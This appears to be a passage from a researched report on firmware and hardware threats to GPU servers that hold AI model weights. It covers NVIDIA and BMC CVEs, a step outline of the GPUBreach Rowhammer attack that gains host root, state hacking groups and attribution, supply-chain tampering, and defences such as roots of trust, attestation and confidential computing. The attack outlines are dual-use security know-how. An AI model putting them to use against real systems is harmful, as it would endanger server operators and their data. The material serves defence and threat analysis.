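| CVE-2024-0114 | March 2025 | Management controller on Hopper HGX | Administrator on the server's own controller | Code execution |
| CVE-2025-23301 | September 2025 | GPU firmware on HGX and DGX | A local account | Denial of service |
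| CVE-2025-23337 | September 2025 | Management controller on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems | Administrator on the server's own controller | Code execution |
| CVE-2025-33187 | November 2025 | DGX Spark firmware | High privileges | Code execution |
| CVE-2025-23351 | July 2026 | ConnectX and BlueField network cards | A virtual machine's share of the card | Code execution on the card |
| CVE-2026-47626 | August 2026 | DGX Spark firmware | High privileges | Code execution |

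CVE-2024-0141 is the clearest example of a GPU firmware flaw that a cloud customer could exploit. NVD's *CVE-2024-0141 Detail* (2025) describes how someone with a tenant's access to a GPU could write to an "unsupported registry" and put the GPU in a bad state. This could disable the GPU, but NVIDIA does not list data theft or code execution among the flaw's effects. The harm depends largely on whether a restart fixes the GPU. A UAE Cyber Security Council alert rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10 (medium severity) and lists firmware version 1.6.0 as the fix. CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in March 2025, according to GCVE (2025).

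CVE-2025-23301 is a mistake in the GPU firmware's configuration that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access, which manufacturers use to inspect and control a chip during development. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only denial of service as a possible result and scores the flaw 4.2. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* shows that both Hopper and Blackwell systems had the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* describes the same kind of mistake in the LS10, the switch chip that connects the GPUs.

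The two DGX Spark flaws are more serious. CVE-2025-33187 lets privileged users reach protected areas of the main chip, and the UAE Cyber Security Council calls it critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) gives the second a severity score of 8.2. NVIDIA credits its discovery to Alex Matrosov, who also helped disclose the 2026 network-boot flaw. Both flaws show that NVIDIA's firmware can contain mistakes that allow code execution, but DGX Spark is designed differently from the servers that hold large proprietary models.

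### GPUBreach, from GPU code to root on the host

An attacker may not need to alter GPU firmware to threaten the host. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary GPU program to corrupt the GPU's memory and gain root on the host.

GPUBreach uses Rowhammer, an effect in which reading some rows of a memory chip very rapidly disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The researchers aimed it at the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach:

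1. The attacker's program finds places in GPU memory where bits flip.
2. It gets the driver to put some of the program's page tables in one of those places.
3. A flipped bit makes one entry point to another page table. The program can now edit that table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.
4. The program uses the GPU to corrupt data that the driver on the host trusts. This causes errors in the Linux kernel that give the attacker root.

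The second step was difficult because the driver keeps page tables in 2 MB blocks, away from programs' data until the first block is full. Each 16-byte entry normally covers 2 MB of memory, so filling a block would take:

(2 MB ÷ 16 bytes) × 2 MB = 131,072 × 2 MB = 256 GB

No GPU of this kind has that much memory. The researchers found a way to make the driver use smaller pages, which reduced the requirement to about 1 GB.

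The researchers tested the attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud providers also rent out, with error correction switched off. They gained root access and copied secret keys and a language model's weights from GPU memory. They also cut the accuracy of AI models from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single branch in an NVIDIA code library. The attack worked even though the host's IOMMU, which limits the memory that devices can access, was on.

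The result is strong evidence for that GPU and configuration. Error correction can slow the GPU by up to 10% and use 6% of its memory, so switching it off is a realistic choice. The researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default on GPUs of this type. The result is weaker evidence for the H100 and B200, which use a different kind of memory. The researchers knew of no Rowhammer attack on that memory, but they say an NVIDIA notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

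GPU code can also break into the host without Rowhammer. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, describes an attack that exploits a Linux feature giving GPU programs direct access to host memory.

Both attacks matter for firmware because attackers usually start from root access when writing an implant. Without these attacks, a customer whose code runs only on the GPU might never get root access.

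### Network cards and BlueField

An attacker who controls a network card's firmware is well placed to steal data. Customers' prompts and answers pass through the card, and the model may too if the server loads it from network storage. Malicious firmware could read any of this traffic that is not encrypted. It could also send data out without the host's monitoring software detecting the packets. In AI clusters, network cards often move data directly between GPU memory and the network, so the attacker might be able to reach some of the model's weights without going through the host's processor.

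NVIDIA's BlueField cards are data-processing units, which are network cards with their own processors and operating system. Cloud providers use such cards to run firewalls and connect storage without giving the customer control of either. This protects the provider from a customer with root on the host, but an attacker who takes over the card gains the provider's control over the firewalls and storage connections.

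CVE-2025-23351 could give an attacker access to a card that a provider has divided among several virtual machines. Each machine gets a share of the card called a virtual function, and a user with one of these shares could run code on the card itself, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), which lists a critical score of 9.0. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* describes another flaw with the same score, CVE-2026-65094, in BlueField-3's software for presenting virtual network devices. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates NVIDIA's update for these product lines to 28 July.

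When NVIDIA fixed an earlier group of flaws in BlueField, ConnectX, DGX and HGX products in September 2025, there were no reports of attacks, according to heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities*.

Moore highlights BlueField-3 among the results of the 2026 study of management controllers, probably because the card's own controller runs OpenBMC, whose login Moore's team could bypass. runZero has not yet published the technical details, and the BlueField result may come from emulating or analyzing the firmware rather than testing a physical card.

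An intruder in the card's controller would also have a connection to the card's main operating system, through an internal channel that NVIDIA documents as carrying IPMI commands in both directions. The channel does not by itself give the intruder control of the main system, but a flaw in it could help the intruder gain control.

### Trust on the management bus

The server's management controller uses an internal management bus to identify GPUs, network cards, power supplies and other parts, read their sensors and update some of their firmware. Moore found that "bus membership is the only credential", so the controller trusts any device attached to the bus.

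The controller requests a description from each device, and the reply includes the lengths and counts of the data that follows. Moore found controller code that relies on these numbers without checking them properly. A malicious device could give a false length and overwrite the controller's memory. Some of the faulty code handles firmware updates before the signature check, so the check would not prevent this attack.

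An attacker could use a counterfeit part, a second-hand adapter board or a network card with compromised firmware to try to take over the management controller, and through it the host. Isolating the management network would not help, because the attack never crosses it. Moore's evidence comes from studying controller firmware, and no attack of this kind is publicly known.

Trust between controllers has also created vulnerabilities. An HGX board has its own management controller in addition to the server's. CVE-2024-0114 let an administrator of the server's controller become an administrator of the HGX one, and the UAE Cyber Security Council rates it as high severity, with a score of 8.1. An intruder who guessed the server controller's administrator password could therefore have reached both. NVIDIA fixed this on Hopper, but six months later GCVE (2025) listed the same problem in GB200, GB300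 and B300 systems. Some of the affected versions have numbers below 1.0, and one is marked as a development release, so some of this firmware may not have been in customers' servers.

### The Equation Group's disk firmware

The best precedent for an implant in an attached device is a module that Kaspersky described in February 2015. The Equation Group, a highly capable espionage group, used it to rewrite the firmware of hard drives. It worked on drives from more than a dozen brands, including Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. Kaspersky recovered two versions, dating from 2010 and 2013.

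The altered firmware could preserve malware even after the disk was formatted and the operating system reinstalled. It could also create a storage area hidden from the operating system. Kaspersky pointed out that most drives have commands for writing firmware but none for reading it back, so an investigator could not easily check whether a drive was clean.

Kaspersky identified more than 500 victims of the group but found the module on only a few victims' computers. There is strong evidence that the attackers had a working tool and used it selectively, but much less public evidence about what they hid on particular drives, because Kaspersky mainly analysed the module itself.

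The old module would probably not work on the solid-state drives in a modern GPU server, but the method could still work. An attacker would need to get past the drive's signature check, if it has one, and write code for that drive model.

Stealing weights through drive firmware would be harder. If the host encrypts the files before writing them, the drive never handles the unencrypted weights or the key. If the drive does the encryption itself, malicious firmware might be able to read both. Malicious drive firmware could also return a clean boot loader to a scanner and an altered one at the next boot, though Secure Boot should reject the altered one if it has no valid signature.

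## The groups behind these attacks and what links them to AI targets

Most groups known to have worked beneath the operating system are spies who probably serve a government, but criminals use bootkits too. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, analysed 39 bootkit families from 2005 to 2021, some of them only proofs of concept. The users it names include the makers of the Satana and Petya ransomware, as well as APT28 and APT41.

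Some of the links to governments come from prosecutors and former officials. In July 2018 the US Department of Justice charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers over hacking that security companies had attributed to APT28. In September 2020 it charged five suspected members of APT41, as ZDNet's *Chinese APT deploys MoonBounce implant in UEFI firmware* notes. Kaspersky never named a country behind the Equation Group, but a former NSA employee told Reuters in 2015 that the company's analysis was correct.

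BlackTech, a group linked to China, attacks routers. The NSA, the FBI, CISA and two Japanese agencies described its methods in a joint advisory in September 2023. After getting an administrator's login, the group installs an older, genuine version of the router's firmware and alters it in memory so that it stops checking signatures. It can then install a modified version with a backdoor. This is a rollback attack, like the one in BlackX. BlackTech often starts at a small overseas branch, because headquarters tends to trust traffic from its branches. Cisco, whose routers were among the targets, said the intruders used stolen passwords, not flaws in its products, and that its modern devices do not run altered firmware.

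Criminals have also tried to attack firmware stored outside the disk. In 2022 Eclypsium analysed leaked chats in which developers from the Conti ransomware group discussed attacking the Intel Management Engine, a small processor in the chipset, to reach the SPI flash chip that stores the system firmware. The chats show that the work was under way, but nobody has reported finding the resulting malware on a victim's machine.

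| Group | State or criminal | Tool | Usual victims | Who made the attribution, and how firmly | Documented interest in AI or chip companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT41 | Linked to the Chinese state; also accused of crime for profit | MoonBounce (UEFI firmware); BlackX (disk) | Technology, telecoms, healthcare, governments | Kaspersky: medium to high for MoonBounce, medium for BlackX | Hardware makers; probably a Taiwanese computing institute |
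| APT28 | Russian military intelligence, according to US prosecutors | LoJax (UEFI firmware) | Governments | ESET: high | None known |
| Equation Group | Probably the NSA | Hard-drive firmware | Governments, telecoms, energy, research | Kaspersky for the group; former officials for the country | None known |
| BlackTech | Linked to the Chinese state | Altered router firmware | Governments, technology, electronics, telecoms | US and Japanese agencies, without a stated confidence level | Electronics companies |
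| Operators of MosaicRegressor | Unknown, Chinese-speaking | UEFI firmware implant | Diplomats and non-governmental organisations | Kaspersky: low confidence in a link to users of the Winnti malware | None known |
| Author of iLOBleed | Unknown; Amnpardaz suspects a state | HPE controller firmware | Organisations in Iran | Nobody has named a group | None known |
| Ransomware crews | Criminal | TrickBot's firmware checks; Conti's research; controller logins | Anyone who might pay | Security companies; Conti's own chats | Hardware makers such as MSI, for ransom |

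CosmicStrand's author is also unidentified. Security Affairs' *CosmicStrand, a new sophisticated UEFI firmware rootkit linked to China* reports that Kaspersky attributes the implant only to a Chinese-speaking actor. UNC3886, a suspected Chinese espionage group, works close to the firmware level. Google's security company Mandiant reported in March 2025 that the group had planted backdoors on Juniper routers, but these ran inside the routers' operating system.

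### How investigators name a group

Security companies rarely identify the people behind an attack. They link it to earlier attacks through shared features, such as servers, code and victims, and give the cluster a name. The MoonBounce investigation is the best-explained example, because Kaspersky published its reasons for attributing the attack to APT41.

The main evidence linking MoonBounce to APT41 came from ScrambleCross, ordinary malware found on other computers on the victim's network. Some copies of ScrambleCross contacted the same domain as MoonBounce. ScrambleCross appears to be a variant of CROSSWALK, which Mandiant had described as an APT41 tool and Kaspersky had not seen any other group use. Several of the ScrambleCross servers also used an unusual security certificate. Only a few dozen other servers on the internet had it, and the FBI had already listed some of those as APT41's.

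The loaders for ScrambleCross matched those of two groups, Earth Baku and SparklingGoblin, which Kaspersky treats as either other names for APT41 or groups that share a lot with it. That part of the argument relies on other companies' work. For instance, Trend Micro's *Earth Baku Returns* attributes a campaign to Earth Baku because its code resembles that of an earlier one, even though the two used different loaders. If the earlier attribution were wrong, the later ones would be weaker too.

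The MoonBounce firmware code used the same unusual method of looking up Windows functions as xTalker, a set of attack tools seen since at least 2013, mostly against Russian-speaking targets. Kaspersky thinks the same developer, or a close associate, may have written both. It also found malware from a group called SixLittleMonkeys on the network, and links this malware to MoonBounce with low confidence. SixLittleMonkeys and the group behind MoonBounce might share resources or work for the same contractor.

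"APT41" is a loose label. TecnoAndroid's article on BlackX lists Brass Typhoon, Wicked Panda and Barium as other names for it. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *Silver Dragon Targets Organizations in Southeast Asia and Europe* placed another group, Silver Dragon, under APT41's "umbrella". An attack attributed to APT41 may be the work of a particular team, or of someone who only has access to the same tools.

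The stated confidence levels are also imprecise. In its technical analysis of MoonBounce, Kaspersky expressed "medium to high confidence", while in its press release on the same day it expressed "considerable confidence".

The attribution of LoJax is firmer. ESET attributed it with high confidence to APT28, also known as Fancy Bear, because the altered agent contacted servers the group had used before and some victims had other APT28 malware. A Kaspersky text reposted on The Mail Archive also places LoJax on the machines of the group's victims, but it credits ESET with the discovery, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

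### Testing the method on BlackX

Shared code is normally among the best clues to who is behind an attack, but it can mislead when the code was for sale. BlackX's closest relative, BlackLotus, was sold to customers, so the resemblance explains where the design came from but not who used it. Most of BlackLotus's customers are unknown. Malpedia's malware catalogue entry *BlackLotus* lists a 2023 blog post about the criminal group Scattered Spider among its references, which is at best a hint that the group had some connection to the bootkit.

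The 2023 leak doesn't help much in identifying who built BlackX. Maruccia reports in *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit source code has leaked on GitHub* that the leaked version had no code for exploiting the Baton Drop flaw. TecnoAndroid reports that BlackX exploits the flaw much as BlackLotus did, so whoever built it must have got the exploit elsewhere, perhaps from BlackLotus samples or sellers. Researchers had also published a demonstration of the flaw in August 2022. A capable group with no connection to APT41 could have used any of these sources.

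The victims were Central Asian diplomats, who are plausible targets for APT41 but also for other groups. Kaspersky says SixLittleMonkeys has attacked prominent organisations in Russia and Central Asia, so the choice of victims alone would make it a reasonable candidate. This is a guess, since nobody has publicly accused the group of using BlackX.

One of BlackX's spying tools takes its commands through cloud storage, and Check Point Research describes a Silver Dragon backdoor that uses Google's cloud storage. This similarity only weakly links the two groups, because many attackers use popular cloud services.

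State-backed groups rarely borrow from criminals, according to Kaspersky's Georgy Kucherin, but such borrowing is less surprising for APT41. In 2020, US prosecutors accused its members of running ransomware and cryptocurrency-mining schemes as well as hacking more than 100 companies and other organisations. People who do both kinds of work would probably know where to buy a bootkit.

Kaspersky's statement to CNews describes APT41 as a Chinese-speaking group, while The Hacker News and TecnoAndroid call it state-sponsored. The group's language doesn't show who it works for. The link to the Chinese state comes from other sources, including the US charges, which describe one defendant boasting of connections to China's Ministry of State Security.

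Medium confidence in the attribution seems fair, and the reported facts do not support much more. If the attribution is wrong, so is the idea that APT41 switched from firmware implants to a simpler disk-based method.

### Interest in AI and chip companies

Several groups have shown that they can attack firmware, but that does not mean they want anything from AI companies. The evidence of such interest is stronger for chip and hardware companies than for AI developers.

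APT41 has the clearest record. The US charges list computer hardware manufacturers among its victims, and Kaspersky notes that the group's past operations often aimed to steal intellectual property or get into a company's supply chain. In August 2024, Cisco's Talos research group reported an intrusion at a computing institute affiliated with Taiwan's government. Talos attributed the attack to APT41 with medium confidence and said the intruders had taken documents.

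In July 2025 the security company Proofpoint described three China-aligned groups that had sent phishing emails to Taiwan's semiconductor industry earlier that year. One group used a backdoor called Voldemort, which Proofpoint had previously seen only from APT41. Proofpoint judged that this group was not APT41, although the malware alone would have suggested it was.

One of the clearest public cases of an attack on AI developers involves SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group with no known firmware tools. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that the group had sent OpenAI employees emails with malicious attachments, which the company's security systems blocked. Proofpoint had described a similar campaign that May, aimed at fewer than ten people who all seemed to be connected to one leading US AI organisation.

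China's government has a motive to support such attacks. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) says that the country's latest five-year plan makes AI a central priority, but that a chip shortage is holding the country back. Copying a trained model would avoid the need for some of the chips used to train one. But this does not show that any particular group has orders to steal models, or that it would use firmware to do so.

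### No known implant on a GPU server

None of the groups in the table is publicly known to have put a firmware implant on a GPU server to steal a model. Public accounts of attempts to steal AI secrets describe simpler methods. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. An employee with access to such material does not need an implant to steal it. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes program on a work laptop and uploaded it to a personal account.

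AI developers' threat reports mostly cover misuse of their models, so they would not normally reveal an implant. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies. According to Anthropic, the group relied mainly on common hacking tools and stolen logins.

CVE-2024-54085, the flaw in AMI's controller software, comes closest to linking these attacks to AI targets, because attackers have used it and it also affected an AI server. Eclypsium suggested Chinese state-backed espionage groups as the most likely users and named five. This is an informed guess based on the groups' past activity, and no public evidence connects any of them to the attacks.

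One good incident report would change this. It would need to identify the type of server, include the altered firmware so that other researchers could check it, and give some indication of what the intruders were after. ESET and Kaspersky provided most of this for the implants they reported. An AI company that found an implant might prefer not to disclose it, particularly if it could not tell whether its model weights had been stolen.

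### Tampering before delivery

A state that can alter a server on its way to the customer may not have to break into it. The best-documented case involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). An internal NSA document from June 2010, which Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed implants and sent them on. Photographs show people opening a Cisco box.

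In December 2013, *Der Spiegel* published an NSA catalogue of hacking tools from about 2008. One of them, DEITYBOUNCE, altered the firmware of Dell PowerEdge servers and used System Management Mode to run code while the operating system loaded. Another did much the same on an HP server and communicated with a hidden radio device. The catalogue is strong evidence that the NSA had firmware implants for ordinary data-centre servers more than 15 years ago, but it doesn't show how many the agency installed, or where.

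Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had also hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to enforce export rules by catching chips being diverted to China. Some of the trackers were inside Dell and Supermicro servers. A location tracker doesn't read a model's weights, but installing one inside a server meant opening the machine before the buyer received it.

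#### Bloomberg and Supermicro

*The Big Hack*, published by *Bloomberg Businessweek* in October 2018, alleged that Chinese military operatives had got factories to add tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chips supposedly let the attackers in through the management controller. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people.

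Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security specialist quoted by name in the story, said afterwards that the account didn't make sense.

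Bloomberg stood by its reporting and returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, which relied on more than 50 people and described altered firmware as well as added chips. According to the article, the Pentagon found in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending data about their network to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machine. Bloomberg also reported that attackers had reached Intel in 2014 through an infected file from Supermicro's update site. Intel told Bloomberg that it had caught the problem early and lost no data. Supermicro called the article a collection of inaccurate allegations, and the NSA said it could not confirm the Pentagon incident.

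The method is plausible. In December 2018, researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small added device that changed a Supermicro controller's firmware as the controller read it from flash. But Bloomberg's case depends on what people told its reporters. Eight years after the first article, nobody has publicly shown an altered board from a customer's server or published malicious firmware from one. Researchers have published samples of LoJax and the altered firmware behind MoonBounce, so physical evidence from even one of the thousands of servers would have been easy to share, unless it was classified.

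The Intel incident is easier to believe because attackers are known to have tampered with another hardware maker's updates. In 2019 Kaspersky reported that intruders had put malware into ASUS's genuine update program, which carried a valid signature. The malware reached a very large number of computers but targeted about 600 specific ones. Kaspersky connected the attack to Barium, one of the names for APT41. A similar attack on a GPU server maker could reach many AI companies without anyone tampering with a shipment.

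#### China's questions to NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a GPU it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls from US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

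NVIDIA denied that anything in its chips would let someone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which argues that a hidden control would help hackers and hostile states. The regulator has not published a technical finding from an H20. A US bill to require location checks in future chips was only a proposal and is not evidence about chips already sold.

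Outsiders can't fully check NVIDIA's denial either, because so much of its firmware is secret. NVIDIA holds the keys that sign this firmware, so in principle it could produce an altered version that its GPUs would accept, though somebody would still have to install it on the customer's server. Customers of any manufacturer that signs firmware therefore have a reason to control their own updates.

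### AI and the cost of finding firmware flaws

AI has made firmware flaws easier to find, as the discovery of the 2026 network-boot flaw and Moore's study of management controllers suggest. Earlier, in March 2025, Microsoft reported 20 flaws in three open-source boot loaders, including GRUB, and its researchers estimated that an AI assistant had saved them about a week of work.

Attackers can use the same methods, and they already use AI for other parts of an attack. On 2 November 2026 Kaspersky reported that attackers had used AI to help direct their activity inside the networks of educational organisations in Latin America and Africa, though those intrusions didn't involve firmware. There is no public example of attackers using AI to find a firmware flaw and then exploiting it, but victims could seldom tell how attackers had found a flaw.

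After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to test the attack on matching hardware. AI can help with the code, but the attacker has to obtain the server. States can do this easily, and so can criminals if that server model is common enough to rent or buy second-hand.

Manufacturers can benefit from AI first, since they can use it to search their firmware for flaws before selling it. Servers already in use are harder to protect. Once a fix is public, an attacker can use a model to compare the old and new versions and find the flaw, perhaps within hours, while an operator may wait months for an update that suits the server. By making flaws easier to find, AI therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders on older GPU servers, at least until firmware updates become much faster.

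## Preventing, detecting and removing firmware implants

No single measure would have stopped both BlackX and iLOBleed, because the first changed files on a disk and the second changed the firmware of a separate computer. The table compares the main defences against five known attacks and flaws. Most entries are inferences from how each one works.

| Case | Strict network separation | Root-of-trust chip | Attestation | What should remove it |
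|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackX, on the disk | Little help | No help, because the firmware code is unchanged | Should show different boot files | Rebuilding every partition and deleting the attackers' key |
| MoonBounce, in the UEFI firmware | Little help | Should block it at the next start | Should show a changed fingerprint | Rewriting the flash chip from outside, or a new motherboard |
| iLOBleed, in the management controller | Blocks the network route, but not the route from the host | Should block it when the controller next restarts | The host's TPM may not cover the controller | Rewriting the flash chip from outside, or a new motherboard |
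| Network-boot flaw (CVE-2026-97631), in memory | Helps if the installation network is isolated too | No help, because the flash is unchanged | Attackers may be able to fake the record | A restart, and a search for anything the attackers installed |
| Altered settings backup (CVE-2026-65221), in the controller | Blocks the network route | Probably no help, because the settings are unsigned | Probably shows nothing | Erasing the controller's whole flash chip |

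### Keeping intruders away from the controller

Moore gives operators six steps, in order of priority:

1. Switch off IPMI where the server allows it, and limit which addresses can reach Redfish.
2. Close the internal channel from the host to the controller, and stop Linux from loading the drivers for it.
3. Give every controller its own username as well as its own password.
4. Use only Redfish for management, which largely repeats the first step.
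5. Put each controller on its own virtual network, where the layout allows it.
6. Give the controller a dedicated network port instead of sharing the server's.

Switching off IPMI removes the password leak, but it would not have stopped CVE-2024-54085, which attackers exploited through Redfish.

Closing the internal channel makes it harder for root on the host to add a controller account. Blocking the channel's drivers in Linux only slows an intruder down, because root can load them again. A setting in the controller itself is stronger. OpenBMC has a filter for this channel, but the operator has to turn it on. Lenovo lets operators change the channel's privilege level. Neither setting closes the Pantsdown bridges.

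A random username makes the password leak harder to exploit. But in NVIDIA's timing attack, the response time showed how many of a name's first characters were correct. For a name of 12 random lower-case letters, that shrinks the search from about 95 quadrillion names to:

12 positions × 26 letters = 312 guesses at most

Each guess may need repeated timing measurements, but guessing is still easy. NVIDIA worked on fixes with AMI, which supplies the firmware, so the problem should affect only controllers without the update.

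Putting each controller on its own virtual network stops an intruder from using one controller to attack the others. The machine that manages the cluster must still reach every controller, so it becomes the most valuable target on the network.

Some flaws remain after all six steps. Moore recovered the factory password of an older HPE controller without logging in, through a flaw in its SSH service. Moore also found a Huawei controller with a factory-set key for SNMP, a monitoring protocol. The key gives full administrator rights and still works after a password reset. Operators therefore also need to switch off any other services they don't use. None of the six steps protects the controller from a malicious part on its internal management bus.

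The US government gave similar advice in June 2023. SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* lists strong passwords, isolated networks, regular updates and monitoring of the controller's firmware. The guidance also recommends moving workloads to servers that can monitor this firmware, and securing unused controllers because somebody may connect one by accident. Moore dates a federal removal directive with a 14-day deadline to the same month.

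Neal Ziring, technical director of NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in the announcement that organisations frequently overlook defences for these controllers (NSA, 2023). Organisations evidently still overlooked them three years later, when Moore found that more than 60,000 controllers on internal networks disclosed password-derived values.

Cloudflare shows that a large operator can do most of this. Its staff reach the management networks only through designated intermediate machines, and the company disables the controllers' default accounts instead of just changing their passwords. It also logs every login, restart and firmware update. After learning of flaws in its controllers, Cloudflare checked and concluded that nobody had exploited them. Logs from a controller that may be compromised are weaker evidence, because an implant can falsify them, as iLOBleed did. Immediately copying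 each entry to another machine protects existing entries from later tampering, but a compromised controller can still write false new ones.

### Refusing altered firmware

A hardware root of trust moves the first check out of the code that an attacker might have changed. In a typical server design, it works like this:

1. When the power comes on, the root-of-trust chip starts from read-only code and keeps the component it guards, such as the management controller, from starting.
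2. It reads the component's firmware from flash and checks the manufacturer's signature with a key that is anchored in the hardware.
3. It rejects any version older than a stored minimum, so an attacker can't bring back a flawed release.
4. If the checks succeed, it lets the component start. Otherwise, it restores a protected backup or keeps the component switched off.
5. While the server runs, it blocks writes to the flash chip that don't come through an approved update.

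NIST, the US standards agency, set out protection, detection and recovery as the aims behind such designs in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), published in May 2018. Protection means that only authenticated updates can change the firmware. Detection means noticing when the firmware has been changed despite this protection, if possible before the altered code runs. Recovery means restoring a good version, even if the normal firmware is too damaged to use.

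A server that checks only some of its firmware at start-up can still be open to attack. On the Supermicro board that Binarly tested, the start-up check covered the controller's boot loader but not its kernel. The check must also apply to the same copy of the firmware that will run. Hasan describes how an attacker could replace GPU firmware after the check but before the GPU uses it, and proposes locking the memory as part of the check.

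Another weakness is that a management controller may run for months before its next start-up check. Restarting the controllers regularly would bring that check forward and remove malware that exists only in memory. This usually doesn't interrupt the host, so it is one of the easier precautions to take.

#### Caliptra and the protection in current GPU servers

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and other chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Caliptra checks its own firmware, records fingerprints of what the chip starts and signs attestation reports. Outside researchers can read its design, which they can't do with most roots of trust, but they can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches it. Caliptra can also require both the manufacturer's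 and the owner's signatures on its firmware, which would reduce the damage if the manufacturer's key leaked.

As of 2026, NVIDIA's DGX H100, H200 and B200 servers have root-of-trust chips. Other GPU servers are harder to judge because each manufacturer chooses how to protect its own controller and UEFI firmware. The GPU's external chip, Microchip's CEC1736, may also be missing, since an NVIDIA engineer cited by Gu and colleagues lists it only as "if present". NVIDIA's part in developing Caliptra therefore doesn't mean that a particular NVIDIA GPU contains it, and buyers have to ask whether it does.

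Independent audits could make customers less dependent on manufacturers' own claims. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the Open Compute Project launched an audit scheme in 2023 in which approved reviewers examine hardware and firmware and publish reports. In January 2026 it added security requirements specific to each kind of device. An audit covers only the versions reviewed, and a later update can reintroduce a vulnerability, as Supermicro's repeated fixes show.

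### Detecting changes by attestation

Gu and colleagues traced how a customer's software checks an H100, from the first measurement to the final decision:

1. As the GPU starts, it records fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
2. The customer's software collects five certificates that link the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA. It replaces the topmost one with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
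3. It checks the certificates and asks an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked.
4. It requests a report from the GPU and checks the signature.
5. It reads the driver and firmware versions in the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected fingerprints for them.
6. It compares the two sets of fingerprints. If one doesn't match, it rejects the GPU. If they all match, the customer can put the GPU into service.

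This should catch altered firmware in the GPU's flash if the external chip hasn't already blocked it. It misses attacks on genuine firmware after the firmware has started. The software looks up the expected values for whatever version the GPU reports, so an old version with a known flaw could also pass unless NVIDIA has withdrawn it or the customer sets a minimum version.

An attacker who exploits the 2026 network-boot flaw can run code on the host before the server measures its boot loader, and can fake that measurement. A more ordinary problem is that a GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the management controller. According to SecurityWeek's account of the 2023 guidance, implants can spread from controllers without TPM attestation detecting them. An operator needs separate reports from the GPUs, the host, the controller and the network cards, but some older devices can't produce one.

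MoonBounce altered a component that firmware normally measures before running, so attestation would probably have caught the implant on a machine with a TPM. The victim's computer did not have one.

Operators of a GPU cluster can check firmware by comparing servers that should be identical. If one server in 1,000 reports a different firmware fingerprint, they can investigate it without the manufacturer's list of correct fingerprints. The comparison fails if the attacker has altered all the servers.

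### Protecting data on a hostile server

Confidential computing is designed to keep data unreadable even if an attacker controls the server's firmware. On NVIDIA GPUs, it requires a similar feature in the main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor runs the customer's software in a protected virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key the host cannot read. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its own memory and blocks the host from accessing it.

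Data has to cross the untrusted host to get from one protected area to the other. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine therefore agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys on an H100. The sender encrypts the data and puts it in ordinary host memory, and the receiver collects and decrypts it. This copying and encryption slows transfers.

Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who may control the boot firmware, System Management Mode, the host's operating system and the management controller, and may also rewrite the GPU's flash. An implant like MoonBounce, or a controller that reads host memory as Synacktiv's did, should be able to read only encrypted data from the protected virtual machine. The attacker can still switch the server off, and an intruder who gets root inside the virtual machine can probably read everything in it, including the weights.

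#### What outsiders could check

Gu and colleagues tested this protection on one H100. They read the GPU's 16 MB control area in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With the protection off, 7.94% of the reads returned data. With it on, only 0.02% (1,042 locations) did. That is good evidence that the protection works, but the researchers couldn't tell what most of the remaining locations do because NVIDIA doesn't document them.

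The researchers also examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Management commands were encrypted, but the labels around them were not, so an attacker on the host could follow the commands and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some. The duration of large transfers revealed something about their size. The signal that the GPU had finished erasing old data was unprotected, so an attacker might be able to tamper with it. None of these problems exposed a model's weights, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

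Gu and colleagues could not check the most important route for weights. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, transfers models and customers' data, but its relevant parts are closed-source, so they could only infer how CUDA should protect both. Their test system also did not support confidential computing across several GPUs, which large models need. The study is therefore stronger evidence for NVIDIA's general design than for any claim about a frontier model on an eight-GPU server.

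#### Physical attacks

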